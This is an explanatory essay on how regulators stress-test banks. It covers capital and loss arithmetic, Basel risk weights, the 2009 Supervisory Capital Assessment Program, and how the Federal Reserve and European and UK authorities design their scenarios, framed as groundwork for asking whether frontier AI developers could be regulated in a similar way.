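# Supervisory Stress Tests: Regulating Banks by Severe Scenarios, and Whether AI Developers Could Be Regulated the Same Way

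## Bank capital, expected losses and tests against a scenario

A supervisory stress test is a regulator's estimate of how a bank's capital would change in a hypothetical downturn. The regulator specifies a path for the economy, usually a deep recession with falling house and share prices. It then estimates what each large bank would lose and earn along that path, and how much capital it would have left at the lowest point.

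Banks ran stress tests on their own trading positions before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, and the International Monetary Fund used them to judge the stability of countries' banking systems. Tarullo (2024), in *Reconsidering the Regulatory Uses of Stress Testing*, traces their use in setting capital requirements to an emergency test that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, ran in early 2009. (Tarullo oversaw bank supervision there from 2009 to 2017.) Regulators in the European Union, the United Kingdom, China, Japan and several other places now run tests too. Whether a government could regulate frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) in a similar way depends on what makes the tests work for banks, beginning with the role of capital.

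### How a loss reaches capital

Suppose a bank has made loans worth 100. It got 92 of that from depositors and 8 from shareholders, who bought shares or left past profits in the business. The 8 is the bank's equity and, in this simple case, all of its capital.

Capital is a source of funds, which the bank has already lent out. *Bank capital and liquidity*, a 2013 Bank of England primer by Farag, Harland and Nixon, warns against the common habit of speaking of banks "holding" capital, as if it were cash in a vault. The bank must repay deposits but not capital, so capital can shrink without anyone having a claim for the difference.

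| | At the start | After a loss of 3 | After a loss of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 100 | 97 | 90 |
| Deposits | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| Equity | 8 | 5 | −2 |

The bank owes its depositors 92 whatever happens to the loans, so every loss comes out of equity. Once losses pass 8, the bank owes more than it owns and is insolvent.

The damage to everyone else starts well before that point. Suppose regulators, or the investors who fund the bank, insist on equity worth 8% of assets. After losing 3, the bank has 5 of equity against 97 of loans, a little over 5%. It could sell 3 of new shares to bring its equity back to 8. Or it could leave its equity at 5 and cut its assets to 62.5, so that the ratio is 8% again. To do that, it would refuse to renew loans as they fall due, sell what it can, and use the proceeds to pay off depositors. The loss of 3 would then have led the bank to cut its lending by another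 34.5.

Hanson, Kashyap and Stein (2011), in *A Macroprudential Approach to Financial Regulation*, work through nearly the same arithmetic and point to what economists call debt overhang as a reason a bank would choose to shrink. When a bank is in serious trouble, its creditors already expect to lose something. Much of the value of any new equity goes to covering those losses, so shareholders would rather not put it in, even when there are good loans to make.

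When one bank is in trouble, its competitors can lend to its borrowers, but when many banks shrink together, companies lose credit and cut investment and jobs. Banks that sell the same securities at the same time also drive down the price for all of them. Kashyap, Rajan and Stein (2008) compare a fixed capital ratio to a rule that makes a homeowner keep savings for storm damage but forbids spending them when the storm comes, so the homeowner has to sell the damaged house and move somewhere smaller.

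A bank needs more capital to keep lending through a recession than to stay solvent, so a regulator who cares about the wider economy has to aim for the larger amount.

### Expected and unexpected loss

Banks know that a share of borrowers will default every year, even if they can't tell which ones. The expected loss is the average of the possible losses, weighted by their probabilities. For a single loan, it is the probability of default, times the amount the borrower will owe at that point, times the fraction the bank will fail to recover. If a loan of 1,000 has a 2% chance of default, and the bank would lose 40% of it after selling the collateral, the expected loss is 8.

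Banks treat expected loan losses as a cost of doing business and charge borrowers for them. Farag and colleagues give the example of a lender that makes 100 loans of £1 and expects 5 of them to yield nothing. Ignoring other costs, it must charge slightly more than 5% interest to break even. Accounting rules also require provisions, which are amounts charged against profit now for loan losses expected later.

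Capital is there to absorb unexpected losses, meaning losses beyond the expected amount. Suppose the bank in the table can have only two kinds of year. In an ordinary year, which has a probability of 95%, it loses 1. In a severe year, which has a probability of 5%, it loses 7. Its expected loss is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 7, or 1.3, so in a severe year 5.7 of the 7 is unexpected. Even if interest and provisions have fully covered the 1.3, equity drops from 8 to 2.3, which leaves the bank solvent but in no position to lend. A loss of 7 is realistic. Hanson, Kashyap and Stein cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that US banks' credit losses from 2007 to 2010 came to about 7% of their assets.

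By contrast, a bank that loses exactly 1.3 every year has the same expected loss but no unexpected loss, so by this reasoning it could do without capital. The difference between the two banks is how far their borrowers default together. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which national regulators agree international standards, made this point in a 2005 guide to its rules, *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions*. The guide contrasts loans to large companies, which tend to go bad together when the economy weakens, with loans to households, which more often go bad for reasons particular to each household.

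### Risk weights and the ratios of 2007

The leverage ratio is equity divided by total assets, which is 8% for the bank in the table. It gives a government bond the same weight as a loan to a struggling restaurant. A bank that had to hold the same amount of capital against either would have a reason to choose the loan, which is riskier but pays more. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* gives this incentive as the reason regulators also use risk weights.

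A bank's risk-weighted assets are the sum of its assets, each multiplied by a regulatory weight for its riskiness. If 60 of the bank's loans are mortgages with a weight of 50% and 40 are business loans with a weight of 100%, its risk-weighted assets are 30 + 40 = 70. The CET1 ratio is common equity tier 1 capital divided by risk-weighted assets. CET1 is the most loss-absorbing kind of capital and consists mainly of ordinary shares and retained profits, less some deductions. With CET1 of 8, the bank's ratio is 8/70, or 11.4%. If it loses 3 on its business loans, CET1 falls to 5 and risk-weighted assets fall to 67, so the ratio falls to 7.5%.

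The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) lists the capital each large US bank needed in June 2026. Every bank had the same 4.5% minimum plus a stress capital buffer of at least 2.5%, set in part by its test result. The largest banks also had a surcharge. Totals ranged from 7.0% for American Express to 16.0% for the US arm of Deutsche Bank, which had a stress capital buffer of 11.5%. JPMorgan Chase's total was 11.5%.

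Where do the weights come from? The first international agreement, Basel I in 1988, had five of them, from zero to 100%. Basel II, in 2004, let banks estimate their own default probabilities and, in its advanced version, their own loss rates. A formula then turned the estimates into a capital charge, K, for each unit lent:

K = LGD × [ N( (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ) − PD ]

PD is the probability of default in an average year and LGD is the share lost on default. N is the standard normal distribution, G is its inverse, and R measures how closely borrowers' fortunes follow the economy. The part beginning with N is the default rate in a year bad enough to come once in a thousand. Consider a mortgage with a PD of 1% and an LGD of 20%, using the committee's R of 0.15 for home loans. The formula raises the 1% default rate to about 11%. Taking off the expected 1% and multiplying by the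 LGD gives a charge of 2% of the loan, which corresponds to a risk weight of 25%. (Loans to companies get a further adjustment for maturity.)

So the risk weights were already based on a bad year. But they represented the state of the economy with a single number, and they were only as good as the banks' estimates, which came from past data. If a risk weight for mortgages reflects decades of modest losses, it will stay low until larger losses have happened. A scenario, as Tarullo notes, can include a nationwide fall in house prices even if the past data contain none.

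The definition of capital was also loose. Before 2009, US rules required Tier 1 capital of 4% of risk-weighted assets but set no separate minimum for common equity. Tier 1 also included preferred stock and certain other instruments. A bank with a Tier 1 ratio of 6% could be labeled "well capitalized". Washington Mutual, a lender with $312 billion of assets, had a ratio of 7% at the end of June 2007, according to congressional testimony by Jarsulic (2012). It failed in the third quarter of 2008.

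Washington Mutual could have been an outlier, but Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England compared about 100 of the world's largest banks in a 2012 speech published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). Of these banks, 37 failed or needed government intervention after the end of 2006. Their risk-weighted ratios at that date did not differ from the survivors' to a statistically significant degree, but their leverage ratios did, and were 1.2 percentage points lower on average.

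That result doesn't carry over to small banks. Among some 8,500 US banks, most of them small, Haldane and Madouros found that the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not. One possible reason is that US banks already had to meet a leverage requirement, which may have pushed the weaker ones towards riskier assets. Another is that the risks of a small local lender are easier to model. In *Predicting bank failures*, Yang studied 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and found a similar difference by size, though both ratios helped predict failure among smaller banks. Risk-weighted ratios were therefore poor predictors mostly for the large, complex banks that mattered most in the crisis.

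### Three rules for setting capital

A regulator deciding how much capital to require could follow any of three rules.

One approach is to minimise expected cost. Suppose that raising the example bank's equity from 6 to 8 would make loans more expensive and so cost the economy 0.1 a year. In a severe year the bank loses 7, so it survives with equity of 8 but fails with 6. Suppose its failure would cost 10. If the probability of a severe year is 5%, the extra capital prevents an expected cost of 0.5 a year, well above the 0.1 it costs. If the probability is 0.5%, it prevents only 0.05, and the regulator should not require it. The right decision therefore depends on a probability that nobody knows. According to Haldane and Madouros, a typical credit risk model draws on 20 to 30 years of data, which is barely one crisis cycle.

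Under the worst-case rule, or maximin, the regulator ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. For a bank, the worst outcome is the loss of every loan it has made. To be safe against that, it would need 100 of equity for every 100 of loans, with no deposits funding the lending. The Basel Committee considers this case in its 2005 note and dismisses it as so unlikely that holding capital against it would be inefficient.

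The remaining rule is to require banks to survive a named severe scenario. The regulator chooses the scenario and how much capital a bank must have left afterwards, then requires the bank to hold that amount plus the scenario's losses. Hanson, Kashyap and Stein do this calculation for US banks. If investors want equity of about 8% of assets in bad times, and a crisis on the scale of 2007–2010 causes losses of about 7%, banks need about 15% in good times. With a milder loss of 4%, they need 12%. The regulator doesn't have to know how likely the crisis is, but does have to choose how severe it is, and each additional percentage point of losses raises the capital requirement by one point.

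Stress tests follow this scenario rule. The 2026 US test assumed that unemployment rose to 10%, house prices fell by 30% and share prices fell by 58%. The Federal Reserve (2026) projected that 32 banks would lose nearly $708 billion in total and that their combined CET1 ratio would fall from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%, against the minimum of 4.5%. The fall looks small beside the losses because the test also counts the income that banks keep earning in a recession.

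The scenario rule differs from the worst-case rule because its scenarios must be plausible. The Basel Committee's *Stress testing* (2026), a chapter of its current guidelines, calls for scenarios that are "sufficiently severe but plausible", which excludes the loss of the entire loan book and anything else the regulator thinks too far-fetched to prepare for. In effect, the scenario rule is the worst-case rule applied to a limited set of scenarios, a link that decision theorists have made precise. Setting the limit also involves probability, since calling an event implausible means judging it unlikely without giving a figure. A bank can pass the test and still fail in a crisis that its regulator left out of the set.

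Authorities in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom run the best-known tests. The Federal Reserve tests large US banks every year, using its own models and a hypothetical deep recession that it calls the severely adverse scenario. The European Banking Authority coordinates the EU's test every two years. Banks calculate their own results by a common method, and the European Central Bank checks those of the large euro-area banks it supervises. The Bank of England tests the biggest British lenders, now also every two years, and uses the results to help set their capital requirements.

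## The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program of 2009

At the end of 2008, each of the 19 largest US banking groups had more capital than regulators required, but investors did not trust the figures. House prices were still falling, and nobody outside the banks could tell how much more the banks would lose. The Treasury had been buying preferred stock in banks since October, but this had not settled investors' doubts. On February 10, 2009, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators announced that they would test the largest groups against a recession worse than forecasters expected. They called the exercise the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program (SCAP) and published the results on May 7.

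SCAP covered every US-owned banking group with assets above $100 billion. Together they held two-thirds of the banking system's assets and more than half of its loans. Most were familiar lenders such as JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Citigroup, but Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, American Express and the car-loan company GMAC had come under bank regulation only in the last months of 2008. *Macroprudential Supervision of Financial Institutions* (Hirtle, Schuermann and Stiroh, 2009) points out that the test would have missed these four if regulators had run it earlier in the crisis.

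### The two scenarios

The regulators specified two paths for the economy. The baseline was the average of three surveys of professional forecasters, with a path for house prices taken mainly from futures markets. The "more adverse" scenario was a longer and deeper recession.

| | Baseline, 2009 | Baseline, 2010 | More adverse, 2009 | More adverse, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | −2.0% | 2.1% | −3.3% | 0.5% |
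| Average unemployment | 8.4% | 8.8% | 8.9% | 10.3% |
| House prices, over the year | −14% | −4% | −22% | −7% |

In the adverse scenario, house prices fell by more than 27% over the two years. The five groups with the largest trading books also had to assume that their positions were suddenly repriced to reflect market moves as large as those in the second half of 2008. This was an early form of what the Federal Reserve now calls the global market shock.

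The Federal Reserve (2009) gave rough odds for the adverse scenario in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, its paper on the test's design. Based on forecasters' past errors, there was about a 10% chance that unemployment in 2010 would be at least as high as in the scenario. Forecasters' stated probabilities implied about a 15% chance that both GDP and unemployment would turn out as badly. The scenario looks mild beside the once-in-a-thousand year in the Basel formula, although it started from an economy already in a severe recession.

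### Losses, resources and targets

The regulators gave the banks a range of two-year loss rates for each of 12 types of loan. A bank could submit a rate outside the range if it had evidence, and the regulators then made their own final estimates. A second paper, *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Federal Reserve, 2009), gives both the ranges and the results. The main loan types were as follows.

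| | Range, baseline | Range, more adverse | Final estimate, more adverse | Projected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mortgages | 5–6% | 7–8.5% | 8.8% | $102 billion |
| Second mortgages and home equity loans | 9–12% | 12–16% | 13.8% | $83 billion |
| Business loans | 3–4% | 5–8% | 6.1% | $60 billion |
| Commercial real estate | 5–7.5% | 9–12% | 8.5% | $53 billion |
| Credit cards | 12–17% | 18–20% | 22.5% | $82 billion |

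Some of the final estimates lie outside the ranges because the regulators adjusted them to each bank's own loans. On first mortgages, for instance, they projected losses of 3.4% at KeyCorp and 11.9% at Wells Fargo. The projected two-year loss rate across all loans was 9.1%, higher than US commercial banks had suffered in any two years since 1921, including during the Great Depression. Total projected losses, including those on securities and trading, were $599 billion.

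Against this, the regulators counted what the banks would earn before loan losses (interest and fees minus running costs) and the reserves they had already set aside for bad loans. But each bank had to finish 2010 with enough reserves for the losses expected in 2011. Most banks would have to add to their reserves to do that, which reduced the amount available. The net figure was $363 billion.

Several other choices made the test harder. The regulators mostly gave no credit for future cost-cutting or profits on new loans, and a bank could not pass by planning to shrink.

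The target was for each bank to end 2010, in the adverse scenario, with Tier 1 capital of at least 6% of risk-weighted assets and "Tier 1 common" of at least 4%. Tier 1 common was the forerunner of today's CET1 and excluded preferred stock. Virtually all of the shortfall was in common equity.

The two measures were far apart at Citigroup. Its Tier 1 capital was 11.9% of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2008, but only $22.9 billion of that $118.8 billion was common equity. The regulators projected losses of $104.7 billion and resources of $49.0 billion, which left $55.7 billion for capital to absorb. To absorb that and still have common equity worth 4% of its risk-weighted assets, Citigroup would have needed roughly $73 billion more common equity. The regulators, who also accounted for taxes, dividends on preferred stock and assets due to return to the balance sheet, calculated a shortfall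 of $92.6 billion.

### Who was short, and how they raised the money

Nine of the 19 groups needed no more capital, and the other ten were short by a combined $185 billion on their end-2008 figures. By May, asset sales, exchanges of preferred stock for common and good first-quarter earnings had covered $110 billion, leaving about $75 billion to raise. Citigroup covered most of its shortfall in this way, which left Bank of America with by far the largest amount still to raise.

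| | Shortfall on end-2008 figures | Left to raise in May 2009 | Raised by November 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | $46.5 billion | $33.9 billion | $35.9 billion |
| Wells Fargo | $17.3 billion | $13.7 billion | $13.7 billion |
| GMAC | $6.7 billion | $11.5 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Citigroup | $92.6 billion | $5.5 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Six others combined | $22.0 billion | $10.0 billion | $16.8 billion |

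(The six others were Regions, SunTrust, KeyCorp, Morgan Stanley, Fifth Third and PNC.)

The banks had a month to submit a plan and six months to carry it out. The day after the results came out, Wells Fargo issued $8.6 billion of securities and Morgan Stanley issued $8 billion. On November 9 the Federal Reserve (2009) announced that nine of the ten had met their targets without new government money. The exception was GMAC, which received $3.8 billion from the Treasury at the end of December.

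Of the capital that the ten groups added, $39 billion came from issuing new shares and similar securities, and $9 billion came from selling businesses and assets. Another $23 billion came from converting preferred stock into common, which brought in no cash but gave the banks more of the capital that absorbs losses first. *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010), by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives figures for all 19 groups. Their common equity grew by 51% during 2009, rising from 5.3% to 8.3% of risk-weighted assets, but their total Tier 1 capital grew by only 1%, because the banks had mostly replaced weaker capital with stronger capital.

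### Was the scenario severe enough?

Many observers in the spring of 2009 thought the scenario was not severe enough. The economy had weakened since the regulators chose their figures in February, and unemployment reached 9.4% in May. Congress had set up the Congressional Oversight Panel to monitor the bank rescue. The panel's report *Stress Testing and Shoring Up Bank Capital* (2009) warned in June that average unemployment for the year would probably exceed the scenario's 8.9%. The panel recommended repeating the test if that happened. It also worried that the scenario stopped at the end of 2010, because one bank analyst had told it to expect rising defaults on commercial property after that.

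The panel was right about unemployment, which was higher than in the adverse scenario in every quarter of 2009 and ended the year at 10%. But house prices fell by only 2.4% between the end of 2008 and the end of 2009, compared with about 21% in the scenario. GDP also did better than in the scenario and was growing again by the third quarter. In 2010 the recovery continued, and unemployment averaged 9.6%, below the scenario's 10.3%.

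Bank losses stayed well below the projections. GAO halved the projected two-year loss rates to get a rough figure for 2009, which assumes losses arrive evenly. First mortgages lost 1.9%, compared with a halved adverse range of about 3.5% to 4.25%. Commercial property loans lost 2.3%, compared with 4.5% to 6%. Credit cards, where losses depend heavily on whether borrowers have jobs, were the only major category to exceed the halved range, at 10.1% compared with 9% to 10%. The OCC (2010), which regulates national banks and helped run the test, also found that total losses were far below half the two-year projection.

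The Federal Reserve wrote in April 2009 that the adverse scenario was not a worst case, and events bore this out. Unemployment rose above the scenario's path within months. In 2009 alone, GMAC lost more in several categories than the regulators had projected under the scenario for the full two years. Newspapers still sometimes called the scenario a worst case. In late 2009, for example, the Daily Herald contrasted the fall in house prices assumed "in a worst-case scenario" with the much smaller fall that had happened.

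The test's severity came more from its loss rates than from its economic scenario. Some banks told GAO that the loss rates fit a worse economy than the scenario described, and nearly all agreed that the loss rates were the better measure of how demanding the test was. A critic who looked only at the unemployment path could reasonably have called the test too easy, even though it projected heavier losses than those of the 1930s.

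The low losses also do not show that the regulators had been too harsh. The regulators wanted banks to have enough capital to keep lending, which would make the adverse scenario less likely. If they succeeded, losses were low partly because of the test. But other policies were supporting the economy at the same time, and no one can observe what 2009 would have been like without SCAP.

### Why investors believed the results

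Michael Barr worked at the Treasury in 2009 and later oversaw bank supervision at the Federal Reserve. Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, lists five elements that SCAP shares with the tests that followed it:

- a severe but plausible scenario
- models that turn the scenario into losses at each bank
- an amount of capital for each bank, based on those losses
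- publication of the scenario, the basic method and each bank's results
- a judgment by supervisors of how well each bank plans its capital

US supervisors normally keep what they learn in examinations secret, but the Federal Reserve published the results for each bank because, it said, it wanted to reduce uncertainty. Investors could now compare the projected losses for each of the 19 banking groups, by type of loan, with their own estimates.

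They also had reason to think that the figures didn't just reflect the banks' own optimism. The banks submitted their projections in early March, and more than 150 examiners, economists and other staff spent ten weeks reviewing the 19 groups. In *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, a speech given four days after the results, Federal Reserve chairman Bernanke (2009) described how the staff looked for missing information and over-optimistic assumptions and then changed the banks' figures. For loan losses, the staff compared three estimates: the bank's own, one from regulators' models run on the bank's data, and one for the industry as a whole. In present-day terms, SCAP combined bottom-up and top-down testing.

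To compare banks in this way, the regulators needed all of them to report the same data in the same format. Kevin Stiroh, who helped design the test, said in the Yale Program on Financial Stability's *Lessons Learned Oral History Project Interview* (2020) that "you never get that right the first time". The teams had to go back to the banks with questions and corrections. They also checked more than 100,000 individual securities. In April 2009, US accounting standard-setters relaxed the rules for writing down impaired securities. The regulators accepted the change in the baseline scenario but not in the adverse one.

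The results were close to what outsiders expected. Bernanke cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that implied loan losses of about 8% under stress, and a rating agency's estimate of about 4¾% a year, or 9½% over two years. The regulators' estimate of 9.1% fell between them. Hirtle and colleagues think this agreement may explain the good reception better than the regulators' openness does, and they leave open how investors would have reacted to a bad surprise about a particular bank. The regulators did not publish the baseline results or enough of their method for outsiders to repeat the calculations. The Congressional Oversight Panel criticized this, although the two academics it hired judged the approach conservative and reasonable.

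### The test or the guarantee?

Barr's list omits public money, which he says elsewhere in the same speech "played a big role". When the regulators launched the test, the Treasury promised to supply capital to any of the 19 groups that could not raise enough from private investors, by buying preferred stock that could convert into common stock. Hirtle and colleagues observe that this money was available however large a capital shortfall the supervisors found.

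The promise of capital, rather than the test, may therefore have restored confidence. Investors who bought new shares in Bank of America in May 2009 knew that the government would not leave it short of capital. The government had also guaranteed much of the banks' new debt, and the Federal Reserve was lending on a huge scale. The Treasury's facility closed in November without making an investment, but the promise could still have calmed investors, just as deposit insurance calms depositors even when no one claims on it.

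Feldberg and Metrick (2021) reply in *Stress Tests and Policy* that investors "remained skittish" even though the government had put tens of billions of dollars into banks since autumn 2008, after a conventional check that each one was viable. They write that the stress test is widely seen as having done much more to reassure markets, because it gave a credible figure for how much capital the largest banks might need.

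Such a figure would matter even with a guarantee in place, because the guarantee protected the banks, but shareholders could still lose heavily if the government took a large stake and diluted theirs. The Congressional Oversight Panel noted that fear of such dilution can keep private investors away from a bank whose solvency is in doubt. Once regulators said that Wells Fargo needed $13.7 billion, investors could work out what their shares would be worth after the bank raised the money.

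Still, the comparison with the autumn is imperfect because the promise had changed as well as the test. The earlier program provided fixed sums, while the promise that came with SCAP covered any shortfall the test might reveal. Barr points out that bank shares recovered after the results appeared, but the wider market was recovering that spring too. Later statistical studies of share prices provide better evidence of what the disclosures added. The most plausible reading of the episode itself is that the test and the guarantee depended on each other. Investors couldn't judge what the guarantee would cost them until the test estimated the shortfalls. And announcing that a bank was $34 billion short could have started a run if no money had been ready to fill the gap, a danger that some observers raised with GAO. With the money in place, regulators could risk reporting large shortfalls. Disclosure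 alone was not enough, since European regulators began publishing detailed results in 2010 but passed banks that soon failed.

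## How regulators write the scenario

The regulators who designed SCAP were already in a severe recession and only had to imagine it getting worse. The Federal Reserve now writes a new scenario every year, usually when unemployment is low and share prices are rising, which makes it much less obvious how bad the hypothetical recession should be. In 2013 it published a policy statement on how it would decide. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), a proposal to revise that statement, calls the method the "recession approach". Under this approach, the severely adverse scenario should resemble the US recessions since the Second World War. Staff first choose a path for unemployment, then set the other measures of economic activity to be consistent with it.

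A complete scenario has 28 variables, each with a value for every quarter. Sixteen describe the US economy, including house prices, share prices and six interest rates. The other twelve are growth, inflation and exchange rates in the euro area, the United Kingdom, Japan and developing Asia.

### The rule for unemployment

Under the policy statement, unemployment rises by 3 to 5 percentage points over six to eight quarters, or it rises to 10%, whichever gives the higher peak. The table applies this rule to three starting unemployment rates. The middle one is the actual rate at the end of 2025.

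| Starting rate | After a rise of 3 to 5 points | Peak under the rule | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 7% to 9% | 10% | 6 points |
| 4.5% | 7.5% to 9.5% | 10% | 5.5 points |
| 7% | 10% to 12% | 10% to 12% | 3 to 5 points |

If unemployment starts at 4%, even a 5-point rise would leave it below 10%, so the 10% floor sets the peak. If it starts at 7%, the floor has no effect, and the peak may be higher but the rise is smaller. The size of the rise matters more for a bank's future losses, because by the time unemployment has reached 7%, many weaker borrowers have already defaulted, and those losses have reduced the capital the bank brings into the test.

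The Federal Reserve wants the scenario to be harsher in good times to avoid what regulators call procyclicality. If capital requirements fall in a boom and rise in a slump, banks lend too freely in the boom and then cut back when the economy most needs credit. The floor counteracts this because banks have to survive a larger rise in unemployment the further unemployment has fallen, whereas a rule that always added 4 points would do nothing to prevent it.

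The rule works less well when unemployment is already very high, because even then the scenario must add at least 3 points. Unemployment averaged 13% in the second quarter of 2020, so applying the rule mechanically would have produced a peak of 16% to 18%.

### House prices, share prices and the newer guides

The policy statement also has a guide for house prices, which uses the ratio of house prices to disposable income per person. The ratio must fall by at least 25%, or to its low point from the Great Recession if that is lower. If the ratio is now 100 and its low point was 70, it must fall by 30%. If it is now 90, a 22% fall would bring it to 70, so the 25% minimum applies instead. As with unemployment, the scenario gets harsher as the economy heats up, here when houses become expensive relative to incomes.

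In the 2026 scenario, the guide led to a 30% fall in house prices. House prices had risen by 37% in the previous five years, so the fall would only have taken the national index back to about where it was in the third quarter of 2020.

For most other variables, the Federal Reserve relied more on its own judgment until October 2025, when it proposed guides for them too. It finalized its changes to the stress test on September 30, 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026). The final rules were largely the same as the proposals, according to 鲍's Chinese news report *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*.

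The guide for share prices is a formula. Shares fall by 50%, plus half of their gain over the previous year, up to a limit of 10 extra percentage points. US shares rose by about 16% during 2025, so in the 2026 scenario they fell by 58% (50 + 8). If they had dropped by 20% during 2025, they would have fallen by a further 40% in the scenario.

Most of the other guides give a range. Commercial property prices, for example, fall by 30% to 45% and reach their low after eight to ten quarters. The 2026 scenario already followed the proposed guides, and the Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* gives the figures.

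| | End of 2025 | Worst point in the scenario | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 4.5% | 10% | Third quarter of 2027 |
| House prices | – | down 30% | Fourth quarter of 2027 |
| Commercial property prices | – | down 39% | Fourth quarter of 2027 |
| Share prices | – | down 58% | Third quarter of 2026 |
| GDP | – | down 4.6% | Second quarter of 2027 |
| Extra yield on BBB corporate bonds over Treasuries | 1.0 points | 5.7 points | Third quarter of 2026 |
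| 3-month Treasury rate | 3.7% | 0.1% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| 10-year Treasury yield | 4.1% | 2.3% | Fourth quarter of 2026 |

(BBB is the lowest credit rating that still counts as investment grade.)

The Federal Reserve derived the figures for GDP, inflation and the 3-month rate by feeding the unemployment path into a small model of the US economy. Okun's law, a rule of thumb linking jobs to output, converts the rise in unemployment into a fall in GDP. A Phillips curve, which links inflation to unemployment, then lowers inflation from 2.8% to 1% by the end of 2026. Finally, a Taylor rule estimates that a central bank would set interest rates close to zero with inflation that low and an economy that weak. In earlier years staff used a similar model but adjusted its output by hand to fit the scenario's narrative.

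The Federal Reserve looked to recent recessions when setting long-term rates. The 10-year Treasury yield falls by 1.8 points in the scenario, compared with 1.6 points between the third quarter of 2007 and the first quarter of 2009. Falling rates reduce what a bank earns on new loans but raise the value of the bonds it already owns. A recession scenario with falling rates therefore reveals little about a bank whose main risk is rising rates, a gap that became important in 2023.

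### What changed after public comment

The Federal Reserve published a draft of the 2026 scenario in October 2025, received five comments, and replied to them in its *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes* (2026). One commenter thought the scenario was too severe and said that its variables moved together implausibly. The commenter also pointed out that the guide allowed share prices to fall by up to 60%, well beyond their fall in the 2007–2009 crisis.

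The final scenario was slightly harsher than the draft. Share prices fell by 58% instead of 54%, and house prices by 30% instead of 29%. Both changes came from staff applying the same guides to newer data, not from the comments. The formula for share prices produced a bigger fall because the market had risen more than staff had assumed.

The comments did affect the global market shock, which applies to trading positions. In the draft, oil prices rose by 77% while the extra yield on BBB bonds rose by 3.5 percentage points. The Federal Reserve cut the oil price increase to 27.9% to bring the combination closer to past events. In the 2007–2009 crisis, it noted, oil rose by more than 20% while the extra yield rose by over 3.5 points. It also reduced the shock to a common type of mortgage-backed security after a commenter explained that most such securities trade at nearly the same price as another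 type with a smaller shock.

These decisions seem inconsistent. By the Federal Reserve's figures, share prices fell by 46% in the recessions of 1973 and 2001 and by 48% in 2007–2009, so a 58% fall would be larger than in any of those recessions. The Federal Reserve defended that number by saying that scenarios should look forward and may include events "outside of the realm of historical experience". But it treated the lack of a precedent as a reason to make the oil shock smaller. The best defense of the difference is that share prices normally fall in recessions and the scenario only makes the fall larger, while a collapse in credit markets and a 77% rise in oil prices would have different causes and might not happen together. Even so, somebody has to decide which unprecedented events are plausible, because that can't be determined from the guides.

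### The market shock and the failed counterparty

A quarterly path for the economy works well for loans, which go bad over months or years, but a trading desk can lose large sums in days. The eight banks with the largest trading operations, including JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, therefore also face the global market shock. It consists of more than 20,000 simultaneous changes in prices, interest rates and other market measures. For the 2026 test, the Federal Reserve applied them to the positions each bank held on October 17, 2025. The bank takes the loss in the first quarter of the scenario and carries it through every later quarter.

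Staff start with a story, which in 2026 was persistently high inflation and a global recession, with some similarities to the oil crisis of the 1970s. They choose the size of the most important shocks from percentiles of past market moves. They then use statistical models to estimate the thousands of other shocks from how these prices have moved together in the past. Staff base the shocks on one-month moves in markets where a bank can sell quickly, such as government bonds, and on three-month moves where selling takes longer, such as mortgage securities without government backing.

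The market shock doesn't have to be consistent with the rest of the scenario. In the 2026 test, Treasury yields fell over the first year of the recession but rose sharply in the market shock. In the same quarter, a bank could therefore lose money on the bonds in its trading book because rates rose and earn less on its loans because rates fell. This makes little sense as a prediction, but it keeps a bank from passing just because gains in one part of its business offset losses in another.

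A bank's measured loss can depend heavily on the direction of the shock. Treasury yields and commodity prices fell in the 2025 market shock and rose in the 2026 one. Suppose one bank would lose $6 billion if yields rose and $2 billion if they fell, and another bank had the opposite exposure. The second bank would have looked three times as risky as the first in 2025, and the reverse would have been true in 2026, even if neither had changed its positions. 鲍 reports that under rules adopted in September 2026, the Federal Reserve will run two market shocks each year and count whichever produces the larger loss. Both banks would then have a loss of $6 billion every year. This applies the worst-case rule to only two scenarios, so it still misses a bank that is most vulnerable to a different one. Researchers have developed more systematic ways to search for the scenario that would hurt a bank most.

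Another component deals with the failure of a trading partner, or counterparty. It applies to the same eight banks and to Bank of New York Mellon and State Street, which look after securities for other investors. Each bank must assume the sudden default of the counterparty whose failure would cost it the most after the market shock. Banks may leave out certain governments, clearing houses and international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. Suppose a hedge fund owes a bank $5 billion on derivatives and has handed over bonds worth $5 billion as security. At normal prices, the bank is fully protected. After the shock, the fund owes $7 billion and the bonds are worth only $4 billion, so its default could cost the bank $3 billion.

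### Who writes the scenario in the EU and the UK

In the United States, the Federal Reserve both writes the scenario and runs the test. The 2026 scenario covered 13 quarters, and the Federal Reserve measured each bank's capital over the first nine.

In the EU, the European Banking Authority runs the test, but the European Systemic Risk Board and the European Central Bank write the adverse scenario together. The Board is a body of central bankers and regulators who watch for threats to the whole financial system. The Board and the central bank start from the risks they consider most pressing, and give each member country its own three-year path for growth, unemployment and property prices. The 2025 scenario described worsening geopolitical tensions and trade disruption, with the EU's GDP falling by a total of 6.3% between 2025 and 2027.

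Bank of England staff write a five-year scenario under the direction of two committees, one responsible for the stability of the financial system and the other for supervising individual banks. Like the Federal Reserve, the Bank aims for a harsher scenario when risks have been building up, but it relies more on its committees' judgment and less on published formulas. The recession in its 2025 scenario also differed from the American one in that a global supply shock caused it and pushed up inflation, and the Bank's main interest rate rose to 8%. UK unemployment rose to 8.5% and house prices fell by 28%.

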